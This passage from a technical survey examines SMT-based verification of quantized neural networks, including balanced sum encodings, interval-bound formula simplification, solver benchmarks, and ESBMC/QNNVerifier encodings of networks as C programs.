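With k products, both layouts need k − 1 additions. In the linear layout, however, the first product passes through all k − 1 of them before it reaches the total. In the balanced layout, no product passes through more than ⌈log₂ k⌉. For the digit classifier, the difference is large:

| Layer | Products per neuron | Additions per neuron | Longest path, linear | Longest path, balanced |
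|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 784 | 783 | 783 | 10 |
| Second hidden layer | 64 | 63 | 63 | 6 |
| Output layer | 32 | 31 | 31 | 5 |
| Whole network | | | 877 | 21 |

Giacobbe and colleagues report that balancing helps but do not explain why. Path length is a plausible reason. In a linear sum, a conclusion about an early product has to pass through hundreds of additions, each with its own carries, before it constrains the total. In a balanced sum, the solver can learn a clause about one half and reuse it regardless of the other half's values.

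Balancing can also make the circuit smaller. Half of the additions in a balanced tree add two 16-bit products, and each result fits in 17 bits. If every partial sum had only the width it needed, the additions for 784 products would average about 18 bits in the balanced layout and almost 25 in the linear one. Giacobbe and colleagues give all partial sums the same width, so the solver can remove the extra gates only where it detects that the top bits are constant. This is easiest when all terms are non-negative, because the top bits are then zeros.

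### Running times on a digit classifier

To test the balanced layout, Giacobbe and colleagues trained the classifier in floating-point arithmetic and then quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits. The pixels kept their original 8 bits throughout. Each query asked whether one of 300 test images was robust, and the solver had 16 hours to answer. The machine had 64 gigabytes of memory and ran 14 queries at a time. Boolector, a solver specialised in bit-vectors, had these median running times:

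| B | F | Linear sums | Balanced sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 3 h 25 min | 18 min |
| 7 | 3 | timeout | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 4 | timeout | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 5 | timeout | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 6 | timeout | 8 h 58 min |

At 6 bits, balancing made Boolector about eleven times faster. From 7 bits on, Boolector timed out on every query with linear sums. Even at 6 bits, Z3 and Yices2 timed out and CVC4 ran out of memory with both layouts, so Giacobbe and colleagues did not run these three solvers on the wider networks. CVC4 may have failed partly because 14 queries ran in parallel, which left each one less than five gigabytes of memory before the machine had to swap data to disk.

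Giacobbe and colleagues describe the running time as roughly doubling with each additional bit. The median time grows by an average factor of 2.3 per bit, but the first added bit multiplies it by almost five and the last by only 1.6. By the rough estimate above, a first-layer neuron needs about one and a half times as many gates at 10 bits as at 6, while the median time is thirty times as long, so most of the additional time must come from a harder search rather than a larger formula.

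The medians also don't show some failures. Giacobbe and colleagues write that Boolector checked all instances with the balanced layout, but elsewhere in the paper they report that all bit widths finished within the time limit for only 244 of the 300 images.

They then tried a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, which classified 98.56 percent of the test digits correctly. At 6 bits, the method proved 99 percent of the tested images robust, with a median time of 3 hours and 39 minutes. At 7 bits and above, every query timed out. The network has two and a half times as many neurons as the first, but its 6-bit queries took twelve times as long. Balancing probably helps convolutional layers less, because each of their neurons sums only a small window of values.

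Balancing changes only the grouping of the additions in the formula. Henzinger and colleagues later made Boolector much faster by simplifying the formula before passing it to the solver. They concluded that giving the solver the whole network as one formula has limits, and that future methods should connect encoding and solving more closely.

### Newer solvers

Bitwuzla has since succeeded Boolector. Its main procedure for bit-vectors is still bit-blasting, according to Niemetz and Preiner (2026), in *Bit-Precise Interpolation in Bitwuzla*. In SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_BV logic in the Single Query Track* (2025), the leading solvers are close together. The competition used 10,703 problems with a limit of 20 minutes each:

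| Solver | Problems solved | Of these, unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|
| Bitwuzla-MachBV (a variant of Bitwuzla) | 10,523 | 5,594 |
| Bitwuzla | 10,498 | 5,567 |
| Yices2 | 10,491 | 5,567 |
| cvc5 | 9,938 | 5,148 |
| Z3-alpha (a variant of Z3) | 9,370 | 4,778 |

Yices2 solved only seven fewer competition problems than Bitwuzla, although in 2020 it failed on network formulas that Boolector could solve. A good competition result is therefore a weak predictor of performance on quantized networks. Competition problems are also typically much easier. Bitwuzla solved 10,019 of them within 24 seconds each, while Boolector's median time for the smallest digit classifier was 18 minutes.

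Researchers have tested Bitwuzla on quantized networks, but on far smaller ones than the digit classifier. The networks in *Neural Model Checking* have two hidden layers of 8 and 5 neurons, and the formula also contains the hardware design that the network helps to verify. Solving took longer than training in 97 percent of the tasks, and more than ten times as long in 46 percent. Widening the layers to 15 and 8 neurons reduced the share of tasks that finished within five hours from 93 to 74 percent.

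Another way to speed up the solver is to postpone multiplications. In 2024, Niemetz and colleagues extended Bitwuzla with a method that replaces a product x·s with a new variable t that can take any value. If the formula is unsatisfiable even with this freedom, the original formula is unsatisfiable too. Otherwise, the solver checks whether t equals x·s in the solution it found. Suppose the solution has x = 6, s = 5 and t = 7. The solver then adds the rule that t can be odd only if both x and s are odd, which excludes this solution and any other with an odd t and an even factor, and tries again. If none of its stored rules excludes a wrong value, it adds a few individual facts such as 6·5 = 30. It translates the multiplication into gates only as a last resort.

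The method works best on very wide numbers. On a set of 850 smart-contract problems with 256-bit numbers, Bitwuzla solved 111 without the method and 258 with it. When it also postponed whole conditions of the formula, it solved 573. On the general QF_BV problems in the SMT-LIB library, however, it solved 13 fewer than without the method and was a third slower on those that both versions solved.

Postponing multiplications would hardly affect the formulas of Giacobbe and colleagues. By default, Bitwuzla postpones only multiplications of at least 32 bits, and the 8-bit classifier's accumulator has 26 bits. Bitwuzla never postpones additions, which make up most of the circuit when the weights are constants. A formula for LiteRT has 32-bit accumulators and 64-bit rescaling products, so Bitwuzla could postpone its multiplications.

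A more radical alternative avoids bits altogether. Zohar, Irfan and colleagues, in *Bit-Precise Reasoning via Int-Blasting*, translate bit-vector formulas into an extension of integer arithmetic. An m-bit number becomes an integer from 0 to 2^m − 1, and addition subtracts 2^m when the result is too large. A quantized layer looks well suited to this approach, because a product of an unknown and a constant weight is linear. The rescaling t = ⌊s/2^F⌋ is also linear if one writes it as

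2^F·t ≤ s < 2^F·(t + 1).

The result is close to the mixed-integer program of Mistry and colleagues, except that an SMT solver can calculate with exact integers and needs no tolerance. The solver still has to choose a case for every clipping step and find an integer for every rounding.

Niemetz and colleagues also tested this translation, using a version of the solver cvc5. It solved 304 of 1,224 problems with 510-bit arithmetic, compared with 40 for cvc5 with bit-blasting. Over SMT-LIB's whole library, it solved 127,144 of 155,269 problems, while ordinary cvc5 solved 144,829. One weakness was operations on individual bits, because they have no direct equivalent for integers. Niemetz and colleagues report no separate results on neural networks for this translation or for postponed multiplications, so these experiments don't show whether either method helps with quantized networks.

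Solvers can also divide the search among many processors. In SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_BV logic in the Parallel Track* (2025), a solver that splits problems into parts for Bitwuzla to solve finished 27 of 46 problems, while Bitwuzla alone solved 21. In *Massively Parallel Bit-Precise Verification with Bitwuzla and Mallob*, Schreiber, Niemetz and Preiner (2026) connected Bitwuzla to a platform that runs one SAT search on hundreds of processor cores. KIT (2026), the research institute where Schreiber works, reports that the combination won the 2026 parallel competition for quantifier-free bit-vector formulas. Robustness checks on many images are easy to run in parallel, one image per core. A parallel SAT search would help with individual images that take too long, such as those for the 7-bit convolutional network.

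### What an "unsatisfiable" answer rests on

Anyone can check a "satisfiable" answer by running the quantized network on the counterexample. An "unsatisfiable" answer comes without comparable evidence, so relying on it means trusting that the rewriting rules, the bit-blasting and the SAT search are all free of relevant errors. Solver developers optimise this code heavily for speed.

Agreement between independent solvers gives some reassurance that a result is correct. SMT-COMP recorded no wrong answers from any solver in its 2025 single-query results for QF_BV. But in the digit classifier experiment, only Boolector finished, so no second solver confirmed its robustness proofs.

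A proof certificate is stronger evidence. The SAT solver records the clauses it learns, up to the final contradiction, and a separate, much simpler program checks that each clause follows from the earlier ones. The certificate covers only the Boolean formula, so the rewriting and bit-blasting need their own justification. Even a certificate that covered those steps would not show whether the original formula uses the same rounding rule as the device.

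Such checks are already practical for many bit-vector formulas. The 2025 competition included `bv_decide`, a procedure from the proof assistant Lean that uses a formally verified bit-blaster and checks the SAT solver's certificate. It proved 4,011 problems unsatisfiable, compared with 5,567 for Bitwuzla. A version whose name suggests that it skips the final check by Lean's kernel proved only 138 more, so most of the gap must have other causes. In the 2026 SAT competition, KIT entered a SAT solver that checks its proof while searching. It performed significantly worse than KIT's main entry, but it also used a different underlying solver.

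For binarized networks, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a SAT solver and a proof checker that handle whole neurons directly, and obtained checked proofs for 99 percent of the unsatisfiable robustness queries in their benchmark. Checking the proofs exposed a bug in their solver, which they fixed. Multi-bit networks could in principle benefit from checked proofs too, because bit-blasting also ends in a SAT search, but the proofs would have to cover rounding, clipping and long sums of products.

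## Shrinking the formula with interval bounds

After bit-blasting, a solver may need a long search to derive a fact as simple as that a certain sum can never exceed 360. Henzinger and colleagues compute such facts in advance with ordinary arithmetic and use them to simplify the formula before passing it to Boolector. They start from Giacobbe and colleagues' encoding with balanced sums. They use interval analysis to remove clipping steps that can never take effect and to give each variable only as many bits as it needs. They also reuse products that several neurons have in common.

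### Bounds for one neuron

Interval analysis starts from the input bounds in the condition P and works through the network layer by layer. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it uses the lower bounds of inputs with positive weights and the upper bounds of inputs with negative weights. For the highest value, it uses the opposite bounds. Shifting, adding a bias and clipping never reverse the order of two numbers, so the analysis applies these steps to both ends of the interval.

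Take the neuron with weights 24 and −20, bias 4, F = 4 and cap 112, and let both stored inputs range from 0 to 15:

- The sum s lies between 24·0 − 20·15 = −300 and 24·15 − 20·0 = 360.
- Shifting by four places turns these ends into −19 and 22. Adding the bias puts t between −15 and 26.
- Clipping puts the output y between 0 and 26, and the next layer uses this interval for its own bounds.

*Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) uses midpoints and radii for the same calculation. Each input here is 7.5 ± 7.5. The midpoint of the sum is 24·7.5 − 20·7.5 = 30. Its radius is |24|·7.5 + |−20|·7.5 = 330, and 30 ± 330 gives −300 and 360 again. Because the radius uses absolute values, every input widens the interval, whatever the sign of its weight.

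The bounds are exact for this single neuron because the inputs (0, 15) and (15, 0) reach them. In deeper layers the intervals can be wider than necessary but never too narrow, so removing a clip is safe if the bounds show that it cannot change the value.

### Clips that never act

The encoding clips t at 0 and at the cap through two nested conditions. The range of t determines which of them the formula still needs:

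| First input | Second input | Range of t | What remains of the clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 12 to 15 | −15 to −7 | y = 0 |
| 0 to 15 | 0 to 15 | −15 to 26 | lower clip only |
| 12 to 15 | 0 to 3 | 18 to 26 | none, y = t |
| 60 to 80 | 0 to 3 | 90 to 124 | upper clip only |
| 80 to 88 | 0 to 3 | 120 to 136 | y = 112 |
| 0 to 80 | 0 to 15 | −15 to 124 | both clips |

The formula shrinks most when a neuron's output is constant. If a neuron in the digit classifier's first hidden layer always outputs 0, the formula no longer needs that neuron's 784 incoming products or 32 outgoing ones.

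Henzinger and colleagues misprint the condition for dropping both clips as "upper bound ≥ 0 and lower bound ≤ cap". It should require a lower bound of at least 0 and an upper bound of at most the cap. The printed condition holds for the range from −15 to 26, so the formula would set y = t and return −15 for the input (0, 15), where the device returns 0. Once the two constant cases are excluded, the printed condition is always true, so the remaining cases would never apply. The mistake appears in the technical report, the conference version and Lechner's thesis. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) gives a similar case distinction for rounding to nearest and proves it sound. Its case without clipping, like the corrected condition, requires both ends of the range to lie between the clipping thresholds.

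### As many bits as the range needs

The general width rule that Henzinger and colleagues state for the older encoding gives this neuron's accumulator 18 bits. It allows for any 8-bit weights and inputs. With the bounds l and u from interval analysis, they replace it by

b = 1 + log₂(max(|l|, |u|) + 1).

For the range from −300 to 360, the formula gives 1 + log₂ 361 ≈ 9.5. This must be rounded up to a whole number of bits, here 10, which hold signed values from −512 to 511. The printed formula omits the rounding, as does the older rule for its logarithm. The formula occasionally wastes a bit. For example, it gives ten bits for the range from −256 to 255, which fits into nine.

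Rounding 9.5 bits down to 9 could produce a false proof. A 9-bit signed integer can hold at most 255, so the sum of 360 for the input (15, 0) would wrap around to −152 and the output would be 0 instead of 26. No input in the region would then give an output above 19, so a solver would report that the output never exceeds 20, which is false for the device.

With ten bits and without the upper clip, the neuron becomes:

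```
(assert (= s (bvsub
  (bvmul (_ bv24 10) ((_ sign_extend 2) x1))
  (bvmul (_ bv20 10) ((_ sign_extend 2) x2)))))
(assert (= t (bvadd (bvashr s (_ bv4 10)) (_ bv4 10))))
(assert (= y (ite (bvslt t (_ bv0 10)) (_ bv0 10) t)))
```

Only the final sum has to fit, because wrap-around errors in the products and partial sums cancel. Later variables can be even narrower, since six bits are enough for t.

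This code is bit-exact only when both inputs are between 0 and 15. For the input (80, 0), it returns 0, while the device returns 112. A program that generates such formulas must therefore include in each one the condition P used to compute the bounds, and must generate a new formula for each image and radius.

### Shared multiplications

The third simplification reuses products and needs no bounds. Each neuron value x is multiplied by many weights, one for every neuron in the next layer. If two of these weights are 3 and 6, the formula can express 6·x as 3·x shifted left by one bit.

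Henzinger and colleagues process the outgoing weights of each neuron in order of absolute value. A weight of 0 gives the product 0, and a weight of 1 gives the neuron's output. For any other weight, they reuse an earlier product if it gives the right result unchanged, negated or shifted to the left. Otherwise, they add a new multiplication to the formula.

For the weights 0, 1, 3, 3, 5, −5, −6 and 12, the procedure creates only three multiplications, 3·x, 5·x and −6·x. It reuses 3·x for the second 3, shifts 3·x by two places to get 12·x, and negates 5·x to get −5·x. The weight −6 needs its own multiplication because the printed rules do not combine a negation with a shift.

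Such matches are common when weights have few bits. Two random 8-bit weights are equal with probability 1/256. But each pixel in the digit classifier feeds 64 neurons, which form 2,016 pairs, so about eight pairs per pixel would have equal weights. With 6-bit weights, about 32 pairs would. Ignoring sign and factors of two, a 6-bit weight can only be 0, 1 or one of the fifteen odd numbers from 3 to 31.

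Cheng and colleagues had earlier shared partial sums between neurons in binarized networks. Henzinger and colleagues expected this to help little with wider weights, because they considered the chance that two neurons share more than one incoming weight negligible. Lechner later wrote only that this chance falls as the number of bits grows. The chance is not negligible in a layer with 784 inputs, where two neurons with random 8-bit weights would share about three, but sharing three terms out of 784 would still save very little.

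### Results on two image classifiers

Henzinger and colleagues tested the simplified formulas on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small greyscale images of clothing. For each dataset, they trained a network for 6-bit quantization with the same layer sizes as Giacobbe and colleagues' digit classifier. The baseline was the encoding without the three simplifications. Boolector solved the simplified formulas with the SAT solver CaDiCaL and the baseline formulas with either CaDiCaL or an older SAT solver, Lingeling.

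Each query asked whether a correctly classified image keeps its class if every pixel may change by up to ε grey levels. The researchers used different images for each radius. The table counts the queries that each version settled, in either direction, before the time limit:

| Dataset | ε | Queries | Baseline, Lingeling | Baseline, CaDiCaL | Simplified, CaDiCaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 99 | 63 | 92 | 99 |
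| MNIST | 2 | 99 | 0 | 20 | 94 |
| MNIST | 3 | 96 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| MNIST | 4 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 54 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 87 | 2 | 44 | 76 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 90 | 0 | 7 | 73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 43 | 0 | 1 | 27 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The simplifications matter most when the radius ε is greater than 1. On MNIST, the baseline with CaDiCaL solved 23 of the 292 queries with ε ≥ 2, while the simplified version solved 219. Switching the SAT solver to CaDiCaL also increased the total number of MNIST queries the baseline solved, from 63 to 115.

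The 2021 paper prints running times without a unit. Lechner gives the same results in minutes, with 146.7 where the paper has 8,803, so the paper's figures are in seconds:

| Dataset | Time per solved query | Baseline, Lingeling | Baseline, CaDiCaL | Simplified, CaDiCaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | median | 8,803 s | 2,798 s | 5 s |
| MNIST | mean | 8,789 s | 3,931 s | 90 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | median | 6,927 s | 3,105 s | 4 s |
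| Fashion-MNIST | mean | 6,927 s | 3,474 s | 49 s |

Henzinger and colleagues report a speedup of up to three orders of magnitude. The median times show a speedup that large only against the baseline that used Lingeling, a slower SAT solver than the CaDiCaL used with the simplified version. When both versions use CaDiCaL, the medians differ by a factor of about 560 on MNIST and 780 on Fashion-MNIST. These factors probably understate the effect of the simplifications, because the times cover only solved queries, and the simplified version solved many that the baseline could not finish.

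The mean for the simplified version is far above the median because a few queries took much longer than the rest. According to Lechner, at least nine in ten solved queries took about 0.1 minutes. The 318 solved MNIST queries took 7.9 hours in total, so the slowest tenth must have averaged around 14 minutes. So most queries were either easy after simplification or still very hard.

### The contribution of each simplification

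Henzinger and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with one technique switched off at a time to separate the effects. Switching off interval analysis also disables clip removal and minimal widths, leaving only the shared multiplications.

| Version | Solved, of 391 | Total time for solved queries |
|---|---|---|
| All simplifications | 318 | 7.9 h |
| Without shared multiplications | 316 | 7.7 h |
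| Without minimal widths | 315 | 5.1 h |
| Without clip removal | 88 | 83.2 h |
| Without interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 h |

Almost all of the gain comes from removing clips. Differences of two or three queries are too small to interpret. The total time is shorter without minimal widths, but this doesn't show that minimal widths slow the solver down, because three additional queries of just under an hour each would explain the difference.

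In the last two rows, which leave out clip removal, minimal widths and shared multiplications together solved 88 queries, and shared multiplications alone solved 107. Both are fewer than the 115 that the unmodified baseline solved with the same SAT solver. On this network, neither technique helped much without clip removal, and the combination may even have done harm.

Henzinger and colleagues suspect that Boolector's local search, which runs before bit-blasting, is responsible. Both techniques create new dependencies between variables, which could make it harder for local search to improve a guess one variable at a time. They did not test this explanation, and a later comparison raises a doubt about it. Lechner and colleagues list the 2021 method as proving 99 percent of the MNIST images robust at ε = 1 and 53 percent at ε = 4. The method had solved 99 and 54 queries, each from a sample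 of 100 images, so nearly every solved query must have been a proof of robustness. Local search cannot prove robustness, so weakening it should have lost few of these results.

Another possible reason is that the solver already does some of the same work. Solvers commonly store identical terms only once, so two neurons that both use 24·x would share the product anyway. Bit-blasting can also remove gates whose inputs are constant.

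Clip removal, by contrast, relies on bounds that are hard to derive from individual bits and carries. Interval analysis computes each bound with one multiplication and one addition per weight, and each clip removed reduces the number of cases the solver must consider.

### Why wider regions weaken the bounds

In the first layer, the radius of a sum is proportional to the radius of its inputs. If a neuron has 784 inputs and its weights have an average absolute value of 2, changing every pixel by one grey level can move its sum by up to 1,568, and changing every pixel by four can move it by up to 6,272. A wider interval is more likely to contain 0 or the cap, and if it does, the corresponding clip has to stay in the formula.

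In deeper layers, interval analysis also loses information about how neurons depend on each other. Suppose two copies of the example neuron receive the same inputs and the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The difference is always 0, but interval analysis treats the outputs as independent, so for inputs between 0 and 15 it allows any difference from −26 to 26. For the smaller region where t lies between 18 and 26, it allows only −8 to 8. The error grows with the input region, and every further layer can add to it.

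The cap limits this growth because no output interval can extend beyond 0 to 112. Henzinger and colleagues give this as a reason for choosing intervals over more elaborate methods. But an interval that covers the whole range provides no information for bounding the next layer. When Lechner and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the intervals of inner neurons reached the ends of the representable range, although the neurons' actual values did not. One network classified 83.1 percent of the test images correctly, but the method could not prove any of them robust at ε = 1.

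A zonotope tracks some of the dependencies. It writes each value as a linear combination of shared unknowns between −1 and 1, so any part that two neurons have in common cancels when the next layer subtracts one from the other. If the two copies above rounded to nearest and needed no clipping, only their rounding errors would remain, and the bounds on their difference would be −1 and 1.

Zonotopes also become imprecise over large regions. Debbas and colleagues used them to bound the difference between quantized and real-valued versions of aircraft collision avoidance networks with five inputs and six hidden layers. When the input radius grew from 3 to 26 steps of 1/256, the average width of the bounds grew from 2.3 to 1,108. At a radius of 19, using 10 bits instead of 6 changed the width by less than 0.3 percent, so almost all of the looseness came from the size of the region rather than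 from rounding.

Weaker bounds are probably one reason the share of solved MNIST queries fell from 100 percent at ε = 1 to 56 percent at ε = 4, but Henzinger and colleagues did not report how many clips remained at each radius. A larger region also makes the search harder, because each pixel can take up to nine values at ε = 4, compared with three at ε = 1.

### Other uses of the same bounds

Interval bounds can sometimes decide a query without a solver. If the lower bound of the correct output is above the upper bounds of all the others, the image is robust. Lechner and colleagues built a complete method on this test. When the test fails, their program searches for a counterexample by gradient descent. If it finds none, it splits the widest input interval and tries again on each half. The splitting must eventually end because the inputs are integers, and the bounds are exact once a region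 contains only one input.

Splitting helps much less when there are many inputs. In the example neuron, restricting the second input to 0 to 7 raises the lower bound of the sum from −300 to −140, but halving the interval of one pixel among 784 hardly changes the sum. With a limit of 20 seconds per image, splitting reduced the share of undecided MNIST images at ε = 4 only from 3.51 to 3.47 percent. The method still proved 95.6 percent of the images robust because Lechner and colleagues had trained the network to keep its intervals narrow, so the result is weak evidence about networks trained in the usual way.

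Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, use interval bounds to shrink an integer program instead of a bit-vector formula. Their encoding has one yes-or-no variable for each value a neuron can output. The example neuron would need 113 variables for the outputs 0 to 112, 27 if the bounds are 0 and 26, and nine if they are 18 and 26. On networks of similar size to the digit classifier, they report running times two orders of magnitude shorter than those of Henzinger and colleagues' method, and handled radii of up to 30 grey levels.

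## Checking the network as a C program: ESBMC and QNNVerifier

Giacobbe and colleagues and their successors use a special-purpose program to generate the formula from a network's weights. Sena and colleagues instead start from C code and use ESBMC, a model checker for ordinary C programs, to generate the formula. The rounding rule is a line of C that an engineer can read, change or copy from the device's own software. ESBMC also applies simplifications that its developers built for other kinds of programs.

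### From C code to a counterexample

The two-neuron network f = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂) violated its requirement f ≥ 2.7 when the device stored the inputs as 47 and 31 sixty-fourths. Suppose each stored input may now move by one step in either direction. As a C program, the query looks like this:

```
int fxp_mult(int p, int q) { return (p * q) >> 6; }   // F = 6
int fxp_add(int p, int q)  { return p + q; }

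int main() {
  int x1 = nondet_int(), x2 = nondet_int();
  __ESBMC_assume(46 <= x1 && x1 <= 48);
  __ESBMC_assume(30 <= x2 && x2 <= 32);

  int a = fxp_add(fxp_mult(128, x1), fxp_mult(-192, x2));
  int b = fxp_add(fxp_mult(64, x1), fxp_mult(256, x2));
  a = a < 0 ? 0 : a;                                  // ReLU
  b = b < 0 ? 0 : b;
  int y = fxp_add(a, b);
  assert(y >= 173);
}
```

The function `nondet_int` returns an unknown integer, so a single run of ESBMC covers all inputs. An `assume` statement discards every execution in which its condition is false, and the two here leave nine inputs. The `assert` statement requires the stored output to be at least 173, because 2.7 is 172.8 sixty-fourths.

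ESBMC executes the program symbolically, with formulas in place of numbers. It unrolls every loop, which works because the sizes of the layers are constants. Whenever the program assigns a new value to a variable, ESBMC gives the variable a new name. In the resulting single-assignment form, every assignment is an equation:

```
a1 == ((128 * x1) >> 6) + ((-192 * x2) >> 6)
a2 == (a1 < 0 ? 0 : a1)
b1 == ((64 * x1) >> 6) + ((256 * x2) >> 6)
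b2 == (b1 < 0 ? 0 : b1)
y1 == a2 + b2
```

The variable `a` needs two names because it first holds the weighted sum and then the output of ReLU. ESBMC joins the equations with the assumptions and the negated assertion, y1 < 173, and passes the result to an SMT solver as a bit-vector formula. A C `int` usually has 32 bits, so the vectors have 32 bits too, although no value in this program needs more than 15.

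Four of the nine inputs violate the requirement, and the solver returns one of them, such as x1 = 46 and x2 = 30. ESBMC then prints the values that lead to the violation, here a = 2, b = 166 and y = 168. If the assertion were `y >= 168`, the formula would have no solution and ESBMC would report success.

Song, Manino and colleagues (2021), in *QNNVerifier*, turned the method into an open-source tool with five steps:

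1. The tool converts a network from a Keras, TensorFlow, ONNX or NNET file into C code.
2. The user adds the `assume` and `assert` statements.
3. Frama-C, a separate program for analysing C code, computes an interval for every neuron. The tool inserts these intervals into the code as further assumptions.
4. The tool replaces arithmetic operators with fixed-point functions and activation functions with lookup tables.
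5. ESBMC checks the resulting program.

The property is ordinary C code, so the user can write any condition that C can express. With the encodings that start from the weights, a new kind of property may require changing the program that generates the formula.

### Rounding after every multiplication

ESBMC's formula is bit-exact for the C program it receives. Whether the proof applies to a device depends on whether the fixed-point functions match the device's arithmetic. Sena and colleagues took their functions from a tool for verifying digital controllers. Their code for a neuron's weighted sum contains a loop with this line:

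```
result = fxp_add(result, fxp_mult(w_fxp, x_fxp));
```

Here `fxp_mult` rounds each product to F fractional bits, as multiplication does in Baranowski and colleagues' theory, before `fxp_add` adds it to the total. If the rounding is downward, a 25-input neuron's sum can be up to 24 steps lower than on a device that rounds only once.

This is easy to correct in C, where the programmer can add the products in a wide integer variable and shift once after the loop, as the device does. But QNNVerifier's ready-made functions use one fixed-point format for the whole network, so a wide accumulator or a different scale for each layer needs hand-written code. Ideally, the device runs the same integer C code that ESBMC checks. The proof then depends on the compiler and the model checker, but not on a separate description of the arithmetic.

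Sena and colleagues chose the number of integer bits so that no neuron overflows. With inputs scaled to between 0 and 1, they used the weights to compute the largest value each neuron can reach. The maximum was 23.3 in one of their networks, which needs six integer bits including the sign, and 53.9 in the other, which needs seven.

### Intervals as assumptions

Frama-C computes bounds by interval analysis, like the bounds that Henzinger and colleagues use to shrink their formulas. In the example above, the sum `a` lies between −4 and 6 before ReLU, and `b` lies between 166 and 176. QNNVerifier writes such a bound as a statement:

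```
__ESBMC_assume(166 <= b && b <= 176);
```

The solver no longer has to derive the bound from individual bits, and the ReLU on `b` becomes redundant. But if the program could reach a value outside the bound, ESBMC would discard that execution, and any violation in it, without a warning.

This risk arises because QNNVerifier runs Frama-C in step 3 and introduces fixed-point arithmetic only in step 4, so the bounds describe the floating-point program. For the single input (0.749, 0.498), the second neuron of the example network has the value 2.741 in real arithmetic, and its interval would be extremely narrow. The device that rounds down computes 171/64, or about 2.672. Assuming a value close to 2.741 would exclude the device's only execution, and ESBMC would report that the network meets its requirement even though the device outputs 2.6875, which is below 2.7.

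Song and colleagues do not mention widening the intervals to allow for rounding. Sena and colleagues describe the steps in the opposite order, with fixed-point arithmetic first, which avoids the problem if Frama-C analyses the fixed-point functions correctly. They also warn in a footnote that the constants in assumptions need careful rounding. A user can test each bound by first running ESBMC with `assert` in place of `assume`. To check whether the assumptions contradict each other, the user can keep them and replace the final assertion with `assert(0)`, which is always false. If ESBMC still reports success, the assumptions are contradictory and the original proof is vacuous.

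### Lookup tables for sigmoid and tanh

ReLU needs only a comparison, but many small networks use smooth activation functions. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−u) rises from 0 to 1, and tanh has a similar shape but rises from −1 to 1. Bit-vector logic has no exponential function, so Sena and colleagues replace these activation functions with tables of precomputed values.

The number of samples determines the table's accuracy. Suppose the slope of the function never exceeds λ in absolute value on an interval of length L. If N samples divide the interval evenly, neighbouring samples are L/(N − 1) apart, and between them the function changes by at most λL/(N − 1). The error therefore stays within ε if

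N ≥ 1 + Lλ/ε.

The sigmoid is steepest at 0, where its slope is 1/4. For the interval from −20 to 20 and an error of at most 0.01, the bound is 1 + 40·0.25/0.01 = 1,001 samples. This bound holds whichever neighbouring sample the table uses. A table that always uses the nearest one would need only 501, because the input is then at most half a gap away. Outside the interval, one constant on each side is enough, because the function is within about two billionths of 0 or 1.

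The tables in the experiments cover a shorter interval, from −6 to 6, and return the limiting values outside it. The sigmoid of 6 is about 0.9975, so the sigmoid table jumps by about 0.0025 at each end.

A table breaks bit-exactness when the device computes the function differently. Suppose B = 8, F = 4, and the device evaluates the sigmoid accurately and rounds the result to nearest. For the stored input 15, which represents 0.9375, the sigmoid is 0.71859, or 11.497 sixteenths, so the device stores 11. A table with steps of 0.01 uses the sample at 0.94, where the sigmoid is 0.71910, or 11.506 sixteenths, so the program under verification stores 12. The table's error is about 0.0005, more than a hundred times smaller than a step of 1/16, but it moves the value across a rounding threshold. Sena and colleagues recommend choosing ε much smaller than the step of the fixed-point format, which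 makes such differences rarer but does not rule them out.

An exact table is possible when the input has few bits. An 8-bit integer can take only 256 values, so a 256-entry table can reproduce any function the device computes, including its rounding. If the device uses a table, the verifier can copy it. At 16 bits an exact table would need 65,536 entries, and at 32 bits about four billion.

Sena and colleagues acknowledge that the tables could lead to false counterexamples or false proofs. They ran all the counterexamples from their main experiments through a MATLAB version of the networks without tables, and all were valid. This check could not test the proofs, since a proof provides no input to run.

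### Speed on two small classifiers

The experiments use two networks. The Iris network identifies iris species from measurements of the flower. It has four inputs, seven hidden neurons and three outputs, and uses tanh activation. The Vocalic network recognises vowels in 5-by-5 greyscale images. It has 25 inputs, hidden layers of ten and four neurons, and five outputs, and uses sigmoid activation.

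The researchers defined nine input regions of increasing size for each iris species and five for each vowel, giving 27 robustness properties for the irises and 25 for the vowels. They checked each property at 8, 16 and 32 bits on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, with no time limit. The runs they call timeouts used too much memory.

They then switched individual techniques on or off:

| Technique | Effect on running time |
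|---|---|
| Expression simplification | without it, no run finished within 128 GB |
| Intervals from Frama-C | up to about 100 times faster on safe properties, no gain on others |
| ESBMC's own interval analysis | almost none |
| Slicing (removing equations that cannot affect the assertion) | small gain, mainly on short runs |
| Constant propagation | none |
| Incremental solving | no gain |
| Balanced sums in the C code | almost none |

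In a robustness query, every input may vary, so constant propagation has no constant inputs to propagate. Slicing removes little because nearly every neuron contributes to the output. In incremental solving, ESBMC calls the solver during symbolic execution to check whether a ReLU can ever take effect, and drops the condition if it can't. Sena and colleagues suspect that these extra calls take more time than they save.

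ESBMC regroups long sums into balanced ones itself, so the grouping of additions in the source code hardly matters. A loop that adds one product at a time and hand-written code that adds in pairs gave the same verdicts, except for one run that failed with the paired version.

ESBMC's own intervals helped little because they cover only integer variables, and the programs also contain many floating-point variables. Frama-C's intervals helped only when no counterexample existed. Excluding impossible values saves work in a proof because the proof has to cover the whole region, but a search for a counterexample can stop at the first one.

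Yices was the fastest solver, in some cases by two orders of magnitude. Bitwuzla and Boolector were almost equally fast, and Z3 failed to finish most runs. In Giacobbe and colleagues' experiment, only Boolector finished. Their formulas contained only bit-vectors, while ESBMC's also contain arrays and uninterpreted functions, a combination for which Yices led the 2020 solver competition. The networks here are also much smaller, so the two results do not contradict each other.

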